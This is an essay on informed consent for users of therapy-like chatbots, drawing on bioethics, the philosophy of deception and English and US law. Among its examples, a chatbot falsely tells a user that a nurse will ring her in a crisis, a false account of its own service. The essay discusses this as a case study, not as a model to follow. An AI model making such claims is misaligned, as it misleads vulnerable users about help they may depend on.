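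Chatbot companies can't justify a quick click on "Agree" by saying that talking to a chatbot is safer than taking a new drug. Many people object to strangers using what they have said in confidence, and most of the users Kwesi and colleagues interviewed worried about outsiders seeing their disclosures. If a company asked its users for permission to train on their most private disclosures and 95% agreed, it should wonder how many had understood the question, and it could find out by asking a sample what they thought they had allowed.

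### What this particular user needs to know

In 2012, Wendler urged researchers to stop trying to dispel the misconception, arguing that what people should understand depends on their circumstances and on the study. Churchill and colleagues objected, and in *Problems with the Consensus Definition of the Therapeutic Misconception* (2013), Wendler restated his conclusion that focusing on the misconception is more likely to undermine informed consent than to promote it.

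A company could put "This is not therapy" at the top of every chatbot screen and assume it had told users enough. A teacher whose school provides the app might read that sentence, agree with it and still not know whether the head teacher can see what she types. A user who sometimes thinks about killing himself could also agree with it and still expect somebody to ring him. Each needs a particular fact that the general statement leaves out. Someone who only wants help falling asleep might make a good decision without either fact.

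The disagreement with Churchill and colleagues is smaller than it sounds. In *Why We Should Continue to Worry about the Therapeutic Misconception*, they also say that consent must be specific to the trial and sensitive to its context. And Wendler's approach would require telling some users the general fact. Denise, for example, misreads the change in her chatbot's tone because she thinks the company must put her first, so if the company wants to include her in the test, it needs to tell her that it doesn't have to put her first.

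Wendler's advice is harder for a chatbot company to follow than for a researcher, who can talk to each of 80 participants. A company can't do that with a million subscribers, although its chatbot could ask a new user what she hopes to get from it and whether she is seeing anyone else for help, and then tell her what matters in her case. The company would still decide what counts as important, and it would lose subscribers by disclosing some of the facts. Researchers are also tempted to leave out whatever might put people off, but an ethics committee reads their consent forms before they recruit anyone.

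## What must be disclosed and what must be understood

Millum and Bromwich distinguish two requirements for consent. The disclosure requirement is what Denise's company must tell her, and the understanding requirement is what she must grasp, which the company can't control. They argue that the two requirements exist for different reasons and that the understanding requirement is much less demanding. They think the standard view of consent confuses the two. On that view, Denise has to understand everything the company has to tell her, so any gap in her understanding threatens her consent.

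### Withholding and misunderstanding

Millum and Bromwich compare two versions of a drug trial. The drug has risks A, B, C and D. In the first version, the researcher knows about A and B, and nobody knows about C or D. She explains A and B and adds that there may be unknown risks, and the participant agrees to take part. In the second version, she also knows about C but doesn't mention it. She tells him the same things as in the first version, and he agrees again.

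His consent seems valid in the first version and invalid in the second. Yet he understands the same things in both, so his understanding can't explain the difference. Millum and Bromwich explain it by saying that the second researcher controlled his decision by choosing what he got to consider. A researcher who keeps quiet about a risk takes the decision away from someone who would have refused had he known, even if she meant to spare him worry.

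From this they work out what a researcher must disclose. She has to tell a participant something if, and only if:

1. she knows it,
2. she has reason to think it is relevant to his decision, and
3. she judges that he would reasonably expect her to tell him.

She must also explain it in a way he can follow. If she knows he speaks only Spanish and describes the risks in English, she controls what he learns just as she would by keeping quiet.

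The understanding requirement comes from what a person must grasp to consent at all. If a patient mishears a doctor's request to draw blood as a question about the traffic and says yes, he hasn't consented to anything. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, hold that a person needs to understand only that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to. Understanding what he is consenting to doesn't normally require knowing its risks or purposes. For example, you can consent to lend a friend your car for an hour without knowing why she wants it.

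This matters for the therapeutic misconception, which Millum and Bromwich list among the keywords of their 2021 paper but don't discuss. Henderson and colleagues defined it as a failure to understand the purpose of research. If people don't need to understand the purpose, the misconception defined this way doesn't invalidate their consent, provided the researchers disclosed the purpose properly. The 2018 paper opens with Miguel, who makes a related mistake. He has advanced lung cancer and joins an early vaccine trial after his oncologist carefully goes through the form with him. A week later, she asks whether he is worried about the risks, and he replies that he is sure it's safe because she is a doctor. On Millum and Bromwich's account, his consent is valid as long as he knew he was agreeing to an experimental injection.

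The car example makes purpose look less important than it is. A man who lets a doctor examine him for cancer hasn't agreed to the same touch for the doctor's pleasure. But Millum and Bromwich can explain this, because they think what a person consents to depends on what the two people have communicated, including what goes without saying.

They illustrate this with Vincent, who agrees to let a doctor put "a needle" into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He doesn't look at the equipment and pictures the thin kind used for blood tests. The biopsy needle is much bigger, and he would have refused it had he known. If Vincent took the doctor to mean any medical needle, he consented to the biopsy needle and only guessed its size wrong. If he took her to mean a blood-test needle in particular, he didn't consent to it.

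If Denise's terms said "We may adjust how the chatbot responds to you", she could likewise read the sentence in two ways. If she takes it to cover any adjustment and only guesses that the company will follow her progress, she has consented to the test of the warmer version. But if she takes it to cover only adjustments for her own good, which is likely if she thinks she is in therapy, she hasn't. So the misconception can invalidate her consent even on an account that requires her to understand very little.

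### Walker and Dougherty

In *I wouldn't have consented if I'd known that could happen* (2014), a talk on medical treatment, the philosopher Tom Walker describes the requirement to obtain consent as conditional. His 2012 paper on the subject separates the information someone needs to consent at all from the information he might want to choose well. A doctor only has to make sure that her patient understands the first kind. The patient must know what she is going to do, under any description that would make it wrong to do without his specific permission.

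This test is useful for chatbots because a company can describe the same act in several ways. By starting a conversation, Denise permits the company to keep her words on a server so that the chatbot can answer her. If the same act can also be described as using her words to build another product, it would be wrong unless she specifically agreed to that use, so she has to understand that use but not details such as the make of the server.

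In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, part of an earlier dispute about deception and sex, Bromwich and Millum accused the philosopher Tom Dougherty of failing to distinguish disclosure from understanding. In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), Dougherty separates them but gives a different reason why disclosure can be enough. Suppose officials dig up hazardous waste, and a pedestrian takes a shortcut across the site and gets hurt. The officials can reply that he chose to walk there only if they took reasonable steps to warn him. If they did and he ignored the warnings, he is responsible for his injury.

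According to Dougherty, consent works the same way. A company that has taken reasonable steps to inform someone can often rely on her agreement even if she chose not to read the information. Sometimes it can rely on her agreement even if she tried to understand the information and failed. For example, a patient might not follow the explanation of a side effect, but know roughly how likely and how bad it is, and accept the risk.

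Dougherty doesn't think disclosure is enough for the most important facts, though. He imagines a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter. A medic could pull him out, with a 50% risk of paralysing him. They could instead wait for engineers to free him safely, but there is a 10% chance that the shelter will collapse and kill him first. The two share no language, so the medic gestures that she will move him, and he gives a thumbs-up. On Millum and Bromwich's account, his consent seems valid, because she has told him all she can and he understands what she is going to do. Dougherty says it isn't, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk or the alternative. The medic may still move him if that is best for him, but his thumbs-up doesn't justify it.

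Dougherty is right about this. A person can accept unknown risks, as the participant in the first version of the drug trial did, but the medic knows of a grave risk and knows the refugee doesn't. So Dougherty requires people to understand the major risks, benefits and alternatives, as well as the act itself. He reads Walker, Millum and Bromwich as requiring only a basic grasp of the act.

They also disagree about why failing to disclose is wrong. Millum and Bromwich think it wrongly controls the person deciding. Dougherty thinks disclosure is meant to help people choose, and reads Walker as holding the same view. Dougherty objects to the control account that a researcher who hands out no information sheets, because she believes nobody reads them, neglects her duty but doesn't control anybody.

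This disagreement matters when a chatbot company is careless. Suppose a start-up never checks how its chatbot answers people who mention suicide, and the chatbot answers them badly. Millum and Bromwich say that a researcher who is negligently ignorant of a risk can't use it to control anyone's decision. In their view, she has failed in a professional duty, but the participants' consent is still valid. Dougherty's version of the duty to disclose covers whatever she could reasonably be expected to know. His version is better here, because otherwise the start-up could keep its users' consent valid by never running the check.

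Stephen Kershnar (2021), in an online discussion of Dougherty's paper, objected to both kinds of account. He argued that valid consent depends only on the consenting person's psychology and how it relates to what happens to him, so it shouldn't matter whether the person seeking consent did her duty. He is right that the information can come from anyone. Millum and Bromwich agree that if Miguel has already learned about a risk elsewhere, his consent is valid, though a doctor who tries to hide the risk from him treats him disrespectfully. But Kershnar's argument also implies that the two versions of the drug trial are alike, and they don't seem to be.

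### What a user must grasp

Together, these accounts suggest that a chatbot user must understand four things for her consent to be valid. The first three come from Millum and Bromwich, and the fourth comes from Dougherty.

1. She is giving permission. If Denise thinks that a button marked "Continue" only takes her to the next screen, pressing it doesn't permit the company to do anything with her words.
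2. She can refuse, and she knows how. If the company turns on training by default, she has to know that the setting exists and how to turn it off. Otherwise, leaving it on isn't a choice.
3. What the company will do that it may not do without her permission. For the subscription, this is the price and how often she will pay it. For training, it is that the company will use her words for something besides answering her. For the test of the warmer version, it is that the company may change how the chatbot treats her for its own reasons.
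4. Any major danger to her, and the main alternative. The man with severe depression who turns down a psychologist's appointment would need to know that the app may not treat his illness and that nobody will come if he is in danger. Denise, whose depression is mild, may be able to manage without the second fact.

Millum and Bromwich would leave out the fourth item. In their example, Billy, who has epilepsy, agrees to let surgeons implant an experimental device in his brain. He stares out of the window while the doctor explains the procedures, and he barely skims the consent form, which contains all the relevant information. Millum and Bromwich accept that enrolling him may be wrong, but if the form and the conversation were clear enough for him to follow, they don't attribute the wrong to invalid consent. They argue that researchers plausibly have a separate duty to help people make good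 decisions, which becomes stricter as the stakes rise.

A chatbot company ordinarily has no such professional duty, so a user who pays as little attention as Billy has less protection. Millum and Bromwich could reply that we should impose the duty on companies rather than make the conditions for valid consent stricter. That would help, but Dougherty's reason for the fourth item would still apply. He thinks the conditions for valid consent should balance our need for protection against the value of being able to deal with other people. It is hard to see what anyone loses if a company has to make sure that a severely ill person knows it won't send help.

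The list doesn't include "this is not therapy." Denise could keep telling her sister that she is in therapy and still validly consent to the nightly exercises, because she knows what they are and they pose no major danger to her.

### What a provider must tell her

The company must disclose more than the user must understand, because disclosure covers anything the company knows, has reason to think relevant, and would reasonably be expected to mention.

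- Whether any human being reads or supervises the conversations. One user may want a clinician to watch over her, while another would type much less if she knew that an employee might read it.
- What the company does with her words, who else can obtain them, whether a therapist's rules of confidentiality apply, and what she can take back. After Kwesi and colleagues' interviews, companies have good reason to think that some of their users are wrong about the law.
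- What will happen if she writes that she is in danger. People decide what to talk about, and when, partly on the basis of who could help them.
- That the company doesn't have to put her interests first, and that it earns more the longer she subscribes. She needs this to judge its advice to keep going.
- That it tests different versions on users, though it needn't say which one she has. Otherwise she may take a random change for a response to her progress.
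- Which conditions researchers have tried the chatbot on, and which it is known to handle badly. Someone with an eating disorder can't infer this from the fact that the chatbot helps people with mild depression.
- What other kinds of help exist. This is a standard part of medical disclosure, and the company could mention doctors, psychologists and free helplines without advertising its competitors.
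- What the price leaves out, such as conversations with a professional, since she may think she is buying them.

The more a product resembles therapy, the more its maker must disclose. Users don't expect a spreadsheet company to tell them that it owes them no loyalty. But if a company gives its chatbot a therapist's manner and invites people to confide in it, they can reasonably expect to be told how it differs from a therapist. Because the company designed its product to encourage Denise's expectations, it can't say that she alone was responsible for them.

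Some disclosures matter even if they would change nobody's decision. Dickert, Eyal and colleagues (2017) argue in *Reframing Consent for Clinical Research* that consent serves seven functions, including transparency and public trust. Telling people that a study is taking place shows them respect and helps them appreciate what they are involved in, which is another reason to tell users about tests.

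But a company can breach a duty of transparency without invalidating its users' consent. Dougherty imagines a politician who illegally conceals a donation. A neighbour invites him to dinner, though she would never have done so had she known. The politician has done wrong, but he isn't trespassing in her house. A chatbot company that hides the name of an investor may likewise break a rule and still have its users' valid consent. It would be different if the investor were a health insurer with access to the transcripts, because users have an interest in knowing about that access when they decide what to type.

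### Terms of service and disclaimers

Millum and Bromwich complain that consent forms for medical research look too much like terms and conditions, with pages of dense legal language in small print. People infer from the format that nobody expects them to read or understand the form, and they sign it as they would click "Agree". If that is a fault in a form that a researcher hands over in person, it is at least as serious in an app, where the user has nobody to ask.

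Dougherty is more forgiving, because he thinks we take responsibility for our ignorance when we tick the box without reading reasonably short terms. But his own example suggests a limit. Suppose the officials put up a sign that begins with "Warning", and the pedestrian reads only that word before taking the shortcut. He can't complain, because he knew there was a danger to read about. The words "Terms of service" don't suggest any danger to Denise. She probably expects something about refunds and passwords, so she has chosen to stay ignorant of the refund policy, but not of what will happen to what she tells the chatbot about her divorce.

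Dougherty also discusses someone who agrees to a surprise and then gets punched. The victim can fairly say that he agreed only to the sorts of things he had in mind. Similarly, by clicking "Agree" on unread terms, Denise can permit the company to store her messages and charge her the advertised price, but not to train a new product on her secrets. That use requires something like the separate opt-in that Larrauri and colleagues propose, with refusal as easy as agreement.

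Whether Denise's consent was valid matters even if the company honestly thought it was. Millum and Bromwich discuss a case from Miller and Wertheimer in which a woman mishears a request to borrow her lawn blower as a request to borrow her lawn mower, and says yes. The borrower does nothing wrong by taking the blower. But if he had asked to own it, she would have grounds to ask for it back once she discovered the mistake. Likewise, if Denise never validly agreed to let the company train on her transcripts, she has grounds to ask it to delete them and stop using them.

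A disclaimer is short enough to read, but a user can read it and still misunderstand the service. Suppose Denise's chatbot opens with "Not a substitute for therapy", then asks how her week has been, remembers what she said about her ex-husband and calls the conversation a session. She could take the disclaimer to mean that a human therapist would be better, that she shouldn't cancel any appointments she has, or that the company included it for legal reasons. She could believe all three and still think that her words are confidential and that someone would phone her in a crisis.

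Suppose a man rents a consulting room, buys a couch and sees people for fifty minutes a week, with a small "Not a therapist" sign by the door. His clients might think he hasn't finished his training, but they would still expect him to keep their secrets, and the sign would be no defense if he published them.

The disclaimer gives users some information and might stop one from leaving her therapist, but it omits most of the facts on the longer list. A company could disclose more by saying "We train new products on what you type unless you switch this off" or "If you are in danger, nobody from this company will call you." Users may or may not benefit from seeing such sentences repeatedly.

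### Users who have been told and still don't know

A company could follow all these rules and still know that many of its users are mistaken. Suppose it states clearly on screen that nobody will call in a crisis, then surveys 1,000 new subscribers and finds that 300 still expect a call. Users like Denise don't have to understand that nobody will call, so the company has met both requirements. It can keep charging those 300 people $15 a month each, or $4,500 in total, while knowing that they are confused.

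Millum and Bromwich give a partial answer: researchers who keep using a method of communication they know doesn't work, when a better one is available, risk exercising the same illegitimate control as researchers who withhold information. So after the survey, the company can't just keep showing the same screen. But suppose it adds a short video and a practice question, and 50 in every 1,000 users still expect the call. If no better method is available, the company has again met the disclosure requirement, even though it knows that about one user in twenty is wrong.

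Dougherty distinguishes between someone who is innocently unaware that a person has misunderstood and someone who knows it, and who must then often try again, though not indefinitely. The company is somewhere in between, because it knows that about 50 people are mistaken but not which ones. It could find out by asking every new subscriber what would happen if she wrote that she wanted to die. Because asking takes so little effort, the company can't call its ignorance innocent. If it asked and then did nothing, it would knowingly be leaving a particular person's mistake in place.

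Some people will give the wrong answer however often the company explains. For most facts, Dougherty would let them go ahead at their own risk, but not a user whose life may depend on the call. Like the refugee, she would be agreeing to something without knowing its main danger. The company shouldn't treat her "yes" as permission to sign her up, but it could make her belief true by paying someone to call.

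## False claims, and mistakes the provider leaves uncorrected

Denise could have come to expect that phone call in several ways.

- Before she subscribed, she asked the chatbot what would happen in a crisis, and it answered that a nurse would ring her.
- The app's advertisement showed a woman crying over her phone at night and then a nurse putting on a headset. Neither the advertisement nor the app mentioned a call.
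- She assumed it by herself, then wrote to the company to say how much safer she felt knowing that someone would ring.
- She assumed it by herself and never mentioned it.

Denise understands the service equally badly in all four cases. But most people would blame the company far more for the chatbot's false answer than for a guess it never heard about. Many would say the false answer also damages her consent in a way that her own guess doesn't. Philosophers have debated this mainly in the context of sex, where lies are common and consent matters a great deal.

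### Lies about deal-breakers

*Sex, Lies, and Consent* (Dougherty, 2013) argues that it is seriously wrong to get someone to have sex with you by lying about a deal-breaker, because the deceived person hasn't validly consented. Many people think it is only a minor wrong if the lie is about something like your job or hair colour, but the paper argues that it doesn't matter how trivial the fact looks to anyone else. A deal-breaker is a fact about the encounter or the other person that would have made the deceived person unwilling, all things considered. If you pretend to admire a stranger's umbrella to start a conversation that eventually leads to sex, the stranger's consent is still valid, provided your real opinion of the umbrella would have made no difference by then. Similarly, a company that falsely claims to have a million subscribers has lied to Denise, but her consent is still valid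 if she wouldn't have cared about the real number.

In Dougherty's most persuasive example, Aisha asks to bring her dog into his flat. She knows he loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him the dog is a Great Dane, and he gives her his key. When he comes home to a Chihuahua, she points out that he agreed to let her dog in. Her defence fails because he agreed to a Great Dane. Dougherty adds that she still couldn't claim to have his consent if she hadn't known about his dislike and had lied just in case he objected to Chihuahuas.

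This is how a company would usually lie. It doesn't know what Denise in particular would refuse, but it might put "completely confidential" on its website because some people would otherwise stay away. If she is one of those people, it has used a lie to get her to agree to something she would otherwise have refused.

Dougherty also explains such cases with a general theory. We permit only what we intend to permit, and our intentions have unspoken limits. For example, someone who agrees to let in a dog doesn't agree to let in a rabid one, even if he never thinks about rabies. So we haven't consented to what happens if any feature of it would make us object.

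The theory has the strange result that a fact neither person knows can invalidate consent. In one example, Courtney lets Candace store antique skis in Courtney's basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney hasn't validly consented. He thinks Candace seems innocent only because her ignorance excuses her.

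Bromwich and Millum agree with Dougherty about lies but reject this theory. They point out that when two near strangers are about to sleep together after a first date, at least one of them is very probably unaware of some fact about the other that would be a deal-breaker. If any such fact voids consent, the couple should first spend at least an hour going through possible deal-breakers. The theory also seems to imply that consent is invalid whenever someone regrets an act because it felt different from what she expected, and that invalid consent becomes valid if she later stops minding. It is also unclear which unknown facts should count. A woman might refuse a man if she learned what he watches on television, but accept him if she also learned that he stands up to bullies.

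The objection about the date is even stronger for a company with a million subscribers. Some would surely cancel if they knew who had invested in the company or which firm ran its servers. On Dougherty's theory, the company could be certain that it was charging some of them without their valid consent, even if it had never misled anyone.

Bromwich and Millum think that lying is wrong because it gives the liar control over the other person. Suppose Yadira wants $50 from Dashawn. She could threaten to post intimate pictures of him online, which would make his consent invalid. Or she could exploit his concern for refugees by saying that she is collecting for refugee children, and then keep the money. Bromwich and Millum think that she controls him just as surely by lying as by threatening him, because she knows which fact will decide the matter and lies about it. Candace doesn't control Courtney,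 because she knows no more about the skis than Courtney does, so Courtney's consent is valid.

The philosopher Neil Manson (2017), in *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex*, defends the view that deception, like pressure, comes in degrees, and that lies void consent only when they concern a strong deal-breaker. Suppose a man dyes his hair to hide his age from a woman he knows avoids older men. She likes him, and might well have changed her mind about older men if she had learned his age, so his age is a weak deal-breaker. Another man lies about his religion to a devout woman who would rather die than sleep with someone outside her faith, so his religion is a strong deal-breaker.

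Bromwich and Millum reply that it doesn't matter how easily the deceived person might have felt differently. Suppose a married man deceives a woman, then tells her the next morning that she would hardly have minded if her life had gone slightly differently. She can answer that he deceived her in the life she actually has. They also think the comparison with pressure fails. We can reasonably expect someone to resist a weak threat, so it doesn't excuse her if she gives in, but nobody can resist a lie she doesn't recognize.

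Bromwich and Millum have the stronger argument, at least about companies. A false promise of confidentiality works on people who are hesitating to subscribe, since those already determined to subscribe don't need it. For the people who are hesitating, confidentiality may be a weak deal-breaker in Manson's sense. It would be odd if the company's lie left their consent valid when they are the customers it was meant to persuade.

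Manson is right that some lies are much worse than others, but this need not be because of how they affect consent. *Consent and Deception*, a short reply to Dougherty, argues that the effect on consent may not fully explain why some sexual deception is seriously wrong. A chatbot company might lie about who wrote its exercises and about whether anyone will call in a crisis. Either lie could void Denise's consent to pay, but only the second could lead to her death.

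### When nobody at the company meant to lie

A chatbot can promise Denise a nurse even if no employee wrote or expected that promise. The company knows it employs no nurses but may not know what its chatbot told her. Bromwich and Millum's account seems not to apply, because it depends on someone using their knowledge to control a decision.

Suppose a gym's salesman tells customers, without the owner's knowledge, that membership includes physiotherapy. The owner hasn't lied to anyone, but she can't reasonably keep the fees of people who joined for the physiotherapy, because they relied on what her own salesman told them about the gym. A chatbot that answers questions about its own service has the same role as the salesman. So if Denise would not have paid without the chatbot's promise of a nurse, her consent to pay is invalid even if nobody at the company is to blame. The company becomes blameworthy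 if it learns about the promise and does nothing, or if it never checked how its chatbot answers such an obvious question.

False statements don't always deceive, however. Dougherty imagines a bar so notorious for tall stories that the regulars believe none of them. Likewise, a user who asks a companion chatbot to play a psychiatrist, and then reads that it trained in Vienna, knows that he is reading fiction. Another user, who finds the same character through a search and sees the label "psychiatrist", might take the same claim literally and be misled.

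### What advertising and design suggest

The advertisement with the nurse contains no false statement, but people can deceive without making one. Bromwich and Millum give the example of a doctor who lists a drug's side effects but leaves out a serious one. Her patient will naturally assume the list is complete. Dougherty similarly argues that if everyone expects people to mention a sexually transmitted disease, someone who says nothing is telling a partner that they don't have one. But Dougherty isn't deceiving his readers by failing to mention the colour of his eyes, because nobody expects him to.

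The advertisement shows a woman crying over her phone and then a nurse putting on a headset, so viewers would naturally conclude that the nurse is about to call her. If the company chose the scene for that reason, it deceived Denise just as if it had promised the call in writing, and her consent fails on the same condition, that she would not have agreed without the call. If a designer used stock footage without thinking, the company was careless. But subscribers will soon start mentioning the nurse, and after that the company can no longer plead carelessness.

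Deception in the chatbot's design is harder to identify. A gentle tone, a weekly "session" and a memory for her children's names may all lead Denise to think she has a therapist's protections. Yet a gentle tone also makes the exercises easier to do, and the chatbot needs to remember what she told it. One test is whether the company would keep a feature if every user knew the truth. It would keep the gentle tone, but it would have no reason to put "Dr" before the chatbot's name or show a picture of a framed diploma if everybody knew that no doctor was involved.

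A company might reply that everyone expects advertisements to exaggerate. Dougherty rejects the same defence of sexual lies, because what matters is whether this particular person was taken in. If impersonating people's husbands became so common that nobody was surprised by it, the women it fooled still wouldn't have consented.

### Mistakes the user makes alone

Manson gives an example of a mistake that nobody else caused. A woman often sees a man called Bob wandering the streets at night in shabby clothes. She thinks he is homeless and leaves out a parcel of winter clothes with a note telling him to help himself. Bob is a well-paid professor who doesn't care how he looks. He can't work out why anyone would give him clothes, but the note is addressed to him, so he takes them. Manson says that her consent is valid and that Bob hasn't wronged her.

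If she had instead put up a sign offering free clothes to the homeless, she would have given permission to a type of person, and Bob isn't of that type. In the same way, a patient who agrees to surgery usually permits any suitable surgeon to operate. If an anaesthetist who isn't qualified in surgery operates while she is unconscious, he acts without her permission. Manson's test is whether somebody else of the right type could have acted on the same consent.

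Denise's subscription is like the parcel, because she chose this particular app and gave her permission to one company on a false assumption about it. But suppose she also agreed that "our care team" could read her conversations, and reasonably took this to mean clinicians. That permission covers any clinician on the team. An engineer who reads her account of her divorce to find examples for a new product does so without her consent, even if nobody lied to her.

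Manson's verdict about the parcel depends on Bob being baffled. If he had heard the woman tell a neighbour that she was leaving clothes for a homeless man, he should have knocked on her door. The company is in that position once it reads Denise's letter, because it then knows that she expects a call, that the call matters to her, and that nobody will ring. It hasn't lied, but if it takes another $15 without telling her, it exploits a mistake that it could correct in one sentence. So if the call is a deal-breaker, her consent to the payments fails from that point on. This reasoning doesn't apply to the earlier payments, because the company didn't yet know of her mistake.

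During her interview, the young woman in Appelbaum's study said she hoped that her medication wasn't chosen by chance. Until then, nobody could have told that she was mistaken, or that random assignment might be a deal-breaker for her. The researchers hadn't hidden the random assignment, so on Bromwich and Millum's account they hadn't controlled her decision to enrol. But they could now ask whether she still wanted to take part, and it would have been wrong to keep her in the trial without asking.

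Companies can also avoid finding out that a user is mistaken. Denise might never write to the company but tell the chatbot that she is glad someone would come if things got bad. No employee reads the message. A company that searches messages for signs that a subscriber is about to cancel could also search them for signs that she expects someone to come. If it searches only for cancellations, it can hardly say that it had no way of knowing what she believed.

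Sometimes the company could not have known that a user believes its chatbot is therapy. Denise never mentions the belief, the company has explained the service clearly, and she answers its questions correctly. Dougherty's 2013 theory implies that her consent is invalid if she would have refused on learning the truth, though the company has a full excuse. Bromwich and Millum would say that her consent is valid, which is the better verdict, at least for ordinary payments. When Courtney learns about Stalin, she can tell Candace to take the skis away, but it is hard to believe that Candace had been trespassing in her basement all winter. Denise can likewise cancel when she learns the truth, but she has no claim to her earlier payments. A user whose life depends on the call is a harder case, but her company should have asked her about it directly.

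### People who thought they were being treated

English judges have dealt with similar mistakes in cases about physical contact since the 19th century. In *Melin, R v* (2019), the Court of Appeal summarised the common law rule that fraud cancels a victim's consent only if it deceives her about the defendant's identity or the nature of the act. Lawyers call deception about the nature of the act fraud in the factum. Deception about surrounding facts that only gave her a reason to agree is fraud in the inducement, which traditionally leaves her consent legally valid.

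The clearest cases of fraud about the act involve supposed treatment. In Flattery (1877), a man persuaded a 19-year-old that sexual intercourse was an operation to cure her fits. In Williams (1923), a man told a 16-year-old that it was a procedure to improve her singing voice, according to later judgments quoted in vLex's *R v Williams (Owen Richard)*. The courts held that neither had consented to sex, because each had agreed only to what she thought was treatment. By contrast, a court in 1888 held that a wife had consented to sex with her husband, although she didn't know that he had a venereal disease, because she knew what the act was. For the same reason, a prostitute was held to have consented when her client cheated her of her payment.

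A dentist's case fell between these. The General Dental Council suspended Diana Richardson in August 1996, but she kept treating patients, who didn't know about the suspension. The Independent's *Suspended dentist did not assault her patients* (1998) reported that the Court of Appeal overturned her convictions on six counts of assault. The prosecution had argued that the patients agreed to treatment by a qualified dentist and so were mistaken about her identity. According to the case summary *Regina v Richardson*, the judges replied that the patients knew who she was. They also held that whether a mistake invalidates consent at common law depends on the nature of the mistake, not on whether the accused caused it by fraud or the victim made it herself. If that is right, how Denise came to expect the call makes no difference to her legal consent.

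Two years later, in *R v Tabassum* (2000), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of Navid Tabassum, who wasn't medically qualified. He had asked women to take part in a breast cancer survey for a database he planned to sell to doctors. He felt the breasts of two of them, supposedly to show them how to examine themselves, and put a stethoscope under a third woman's bra. There was no evidence of a sexual motive. All three said they had agreed only because they thought he had medical qualifications or relevant training. The judges held that the women had consented to the nature of the act but not to its "quality", because they had agreed only to being touched for a medical purpose.

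This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the dentist's acquittal. Tabassum's barrister told the judges that, on their view, Richardson's conduct would be an assault if her case came to court again. The judges distinguished the cases because Richardson's prosecutors had relied only on identity and had never argued about the quality of the act.

Ozan Melin had no medical qualifications either. He gave women what he claimed were Botox injections, and some of them suffered serious harm. His barrister argued that being a doctor couldn't be part of his identity for the purposes of consent, because the law didn't require a doctor to give the injections. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that if a woman had consented only on condition that a medically qualified person treated her, a lie about his qualifications could amount to a lie about his identity. The judges also contrasted Richardson,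 who had withheld information from her patients, with Melin, who according to the prosecution had made false claims.

The judges in 1998 considered it irrelevant how the victim's mistake arose, but the judges in 2019 gave it some weight. The later view is closer to Dougherty's because it depends on what mattered to the particular woman. But the 2019 court didn't go as far as he does, warning that if every false statement voided consent, trivial lies could become crimes.

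The court overturned one of Melin's two convictions because of when he made the false claim. The evidence showed that the woman had already had one treatment and was in the room for the next when Melin told her he was a cosmetic surgeon, about half a minute before the needle went in, so the claim could hardly have influenced her decision to come back. The court upheld the other conviction, which involved a woman who had heard at her first appointment that he was a doctor, returned for a second believing it, and was injured then.

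The same question arises if Denise subscribes in January and the chatbot first promises her a nurse in March. She can't have paid in January because of the promise, but it may be why she started on painful memories alone that night in March, or why she renewed in April.

### From bodies to conversations

We can't tell from the English cases whether a chatbot company has broken the law, because they start from a right not to be touched, whereas people may generally talk to each other without asking permission. Showing Denise a breathing exercise isn't an assault, even if she thinks a psychologist wrote it for her. For sexual offences, English courts also now apply a definition of consent in a 2003 statute instead of developing the old cases, as the Lord Chief Justice explained in *Lawrance, Regina v* (2020).

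They also don't show that consent is morally valid whenever there is no crime. Criminal courts have reason to be cautious, since they can send people to prison. Bromwich and Millum observe that contract law is stricter, and even a minor fraudulent misrepresentation can undo a contract. Paying for a chatbot is much more like making a contract than like visiting a surgeon.

The distinction between an act and its surroundings is still useful, especially for what users confide. Denise types the same words whether the company uses them only to answer her or also to build a product. But if the purpose of a touch can be part of what a patient agrees to, so can the purpose of collecting someone's secrets. By this standard, Denise didn't agree to the company training a new product on her words. The missing phone call is more like the prostitute's missing payment, because Denise is wrong about what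 comes with the exercise rather than about the exercise itself.

This is no reason to treat the phone call as minor. Dougherty objects to the old distinction because it ranks mistakes by their subject, which doesn't show what a person cares about. He thinks each person decides for herself which features of a sexual encounter matter, and Denise can surely do the same with her subscription.

Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021) argue in *Not What I Agreed To* that a deceived person's consent can be valid but cover something other than what happened. In their examples, a man who secretly removes a condom does something his partner never agreed to, while a man who tells a white lie does not. This account fits the training of new models well, because we can say that Denise validly consented to the exercises and the storage they need, but not to the company training models on her words.

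The Tabassum case also shows that a truthful disclaimer may not be enough to make consent valid. One of the three women asked Tabassum twice whether he was a doctor, and both times he truthfully said no. But he also told her that he had done a lot of work for Christie's, a cancer hospital, and she thought he had trained there. His denials didn't correct the belief she was relying on, and the court still found no true consent. A chatbot that says it isn't a therapist, but then tells users that its "clinical team" is looking after them, would be doing much the same.

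He had also told the women about his database, so although they were wrong about his training, they knew roughly why he wanted the information. Denise, by contrast, knows that the chatbot has no medical degree but doesn't know what the company does with her answers.

### What the new laws require

Several American states passed laws on such chatbots in 2025, some of them aimed at false claims. Nevada's Assembly Bill 406 forbids AI companies to state or imply that their systems can provide professional mental health care, or that a chatbot is a therapist. California's Assembly Bill 489 forbids wording, in advertising or in the product itself, that implies a licensed human professional is providing the care. Because both laws cover implications, they apply to signals such as the title "Dr" or a diploma. Neither law requires a company to correct users who reach the same conclusion on their own.

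In August 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced an investigation of Character.AI and of Meta's AI Studio, a tool for creating chatbots, under an older kind of law that bans deceptive trade practices. The investigation concerned chatbots that posed as licensed professionals and promised confidentiality while the terms of service allowed the companies to use the conversations. An investigation isn't a finding of guilt, but his complaint combines two of Denise's possible deal-breakers.

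Other laws require companies to correct a belief even if they did nothing to cause it. Utah's House Bill 452 requires companies that provide mental health chatbots to tell a user that she is dealing with AI before she first uses the chatbot, again if she returns after more than a week, and whenever she asks. New York requires the makers of AI companions to tell users this at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California's Senate Bill 243 requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also, by default, repeat the reminder every three hours and suggest a break.

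All three of these laws correct the belief that the chatbot is human, which Denise doesn't hold. A New York user could see the notice every night for a year and still think that her words were legally confidential and that the company had to put her interests first. New York and California also require companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. A user in danger is therefore more likely to see a helpline number, but nobody has to tell her beforehand that the company itself won't call for help.

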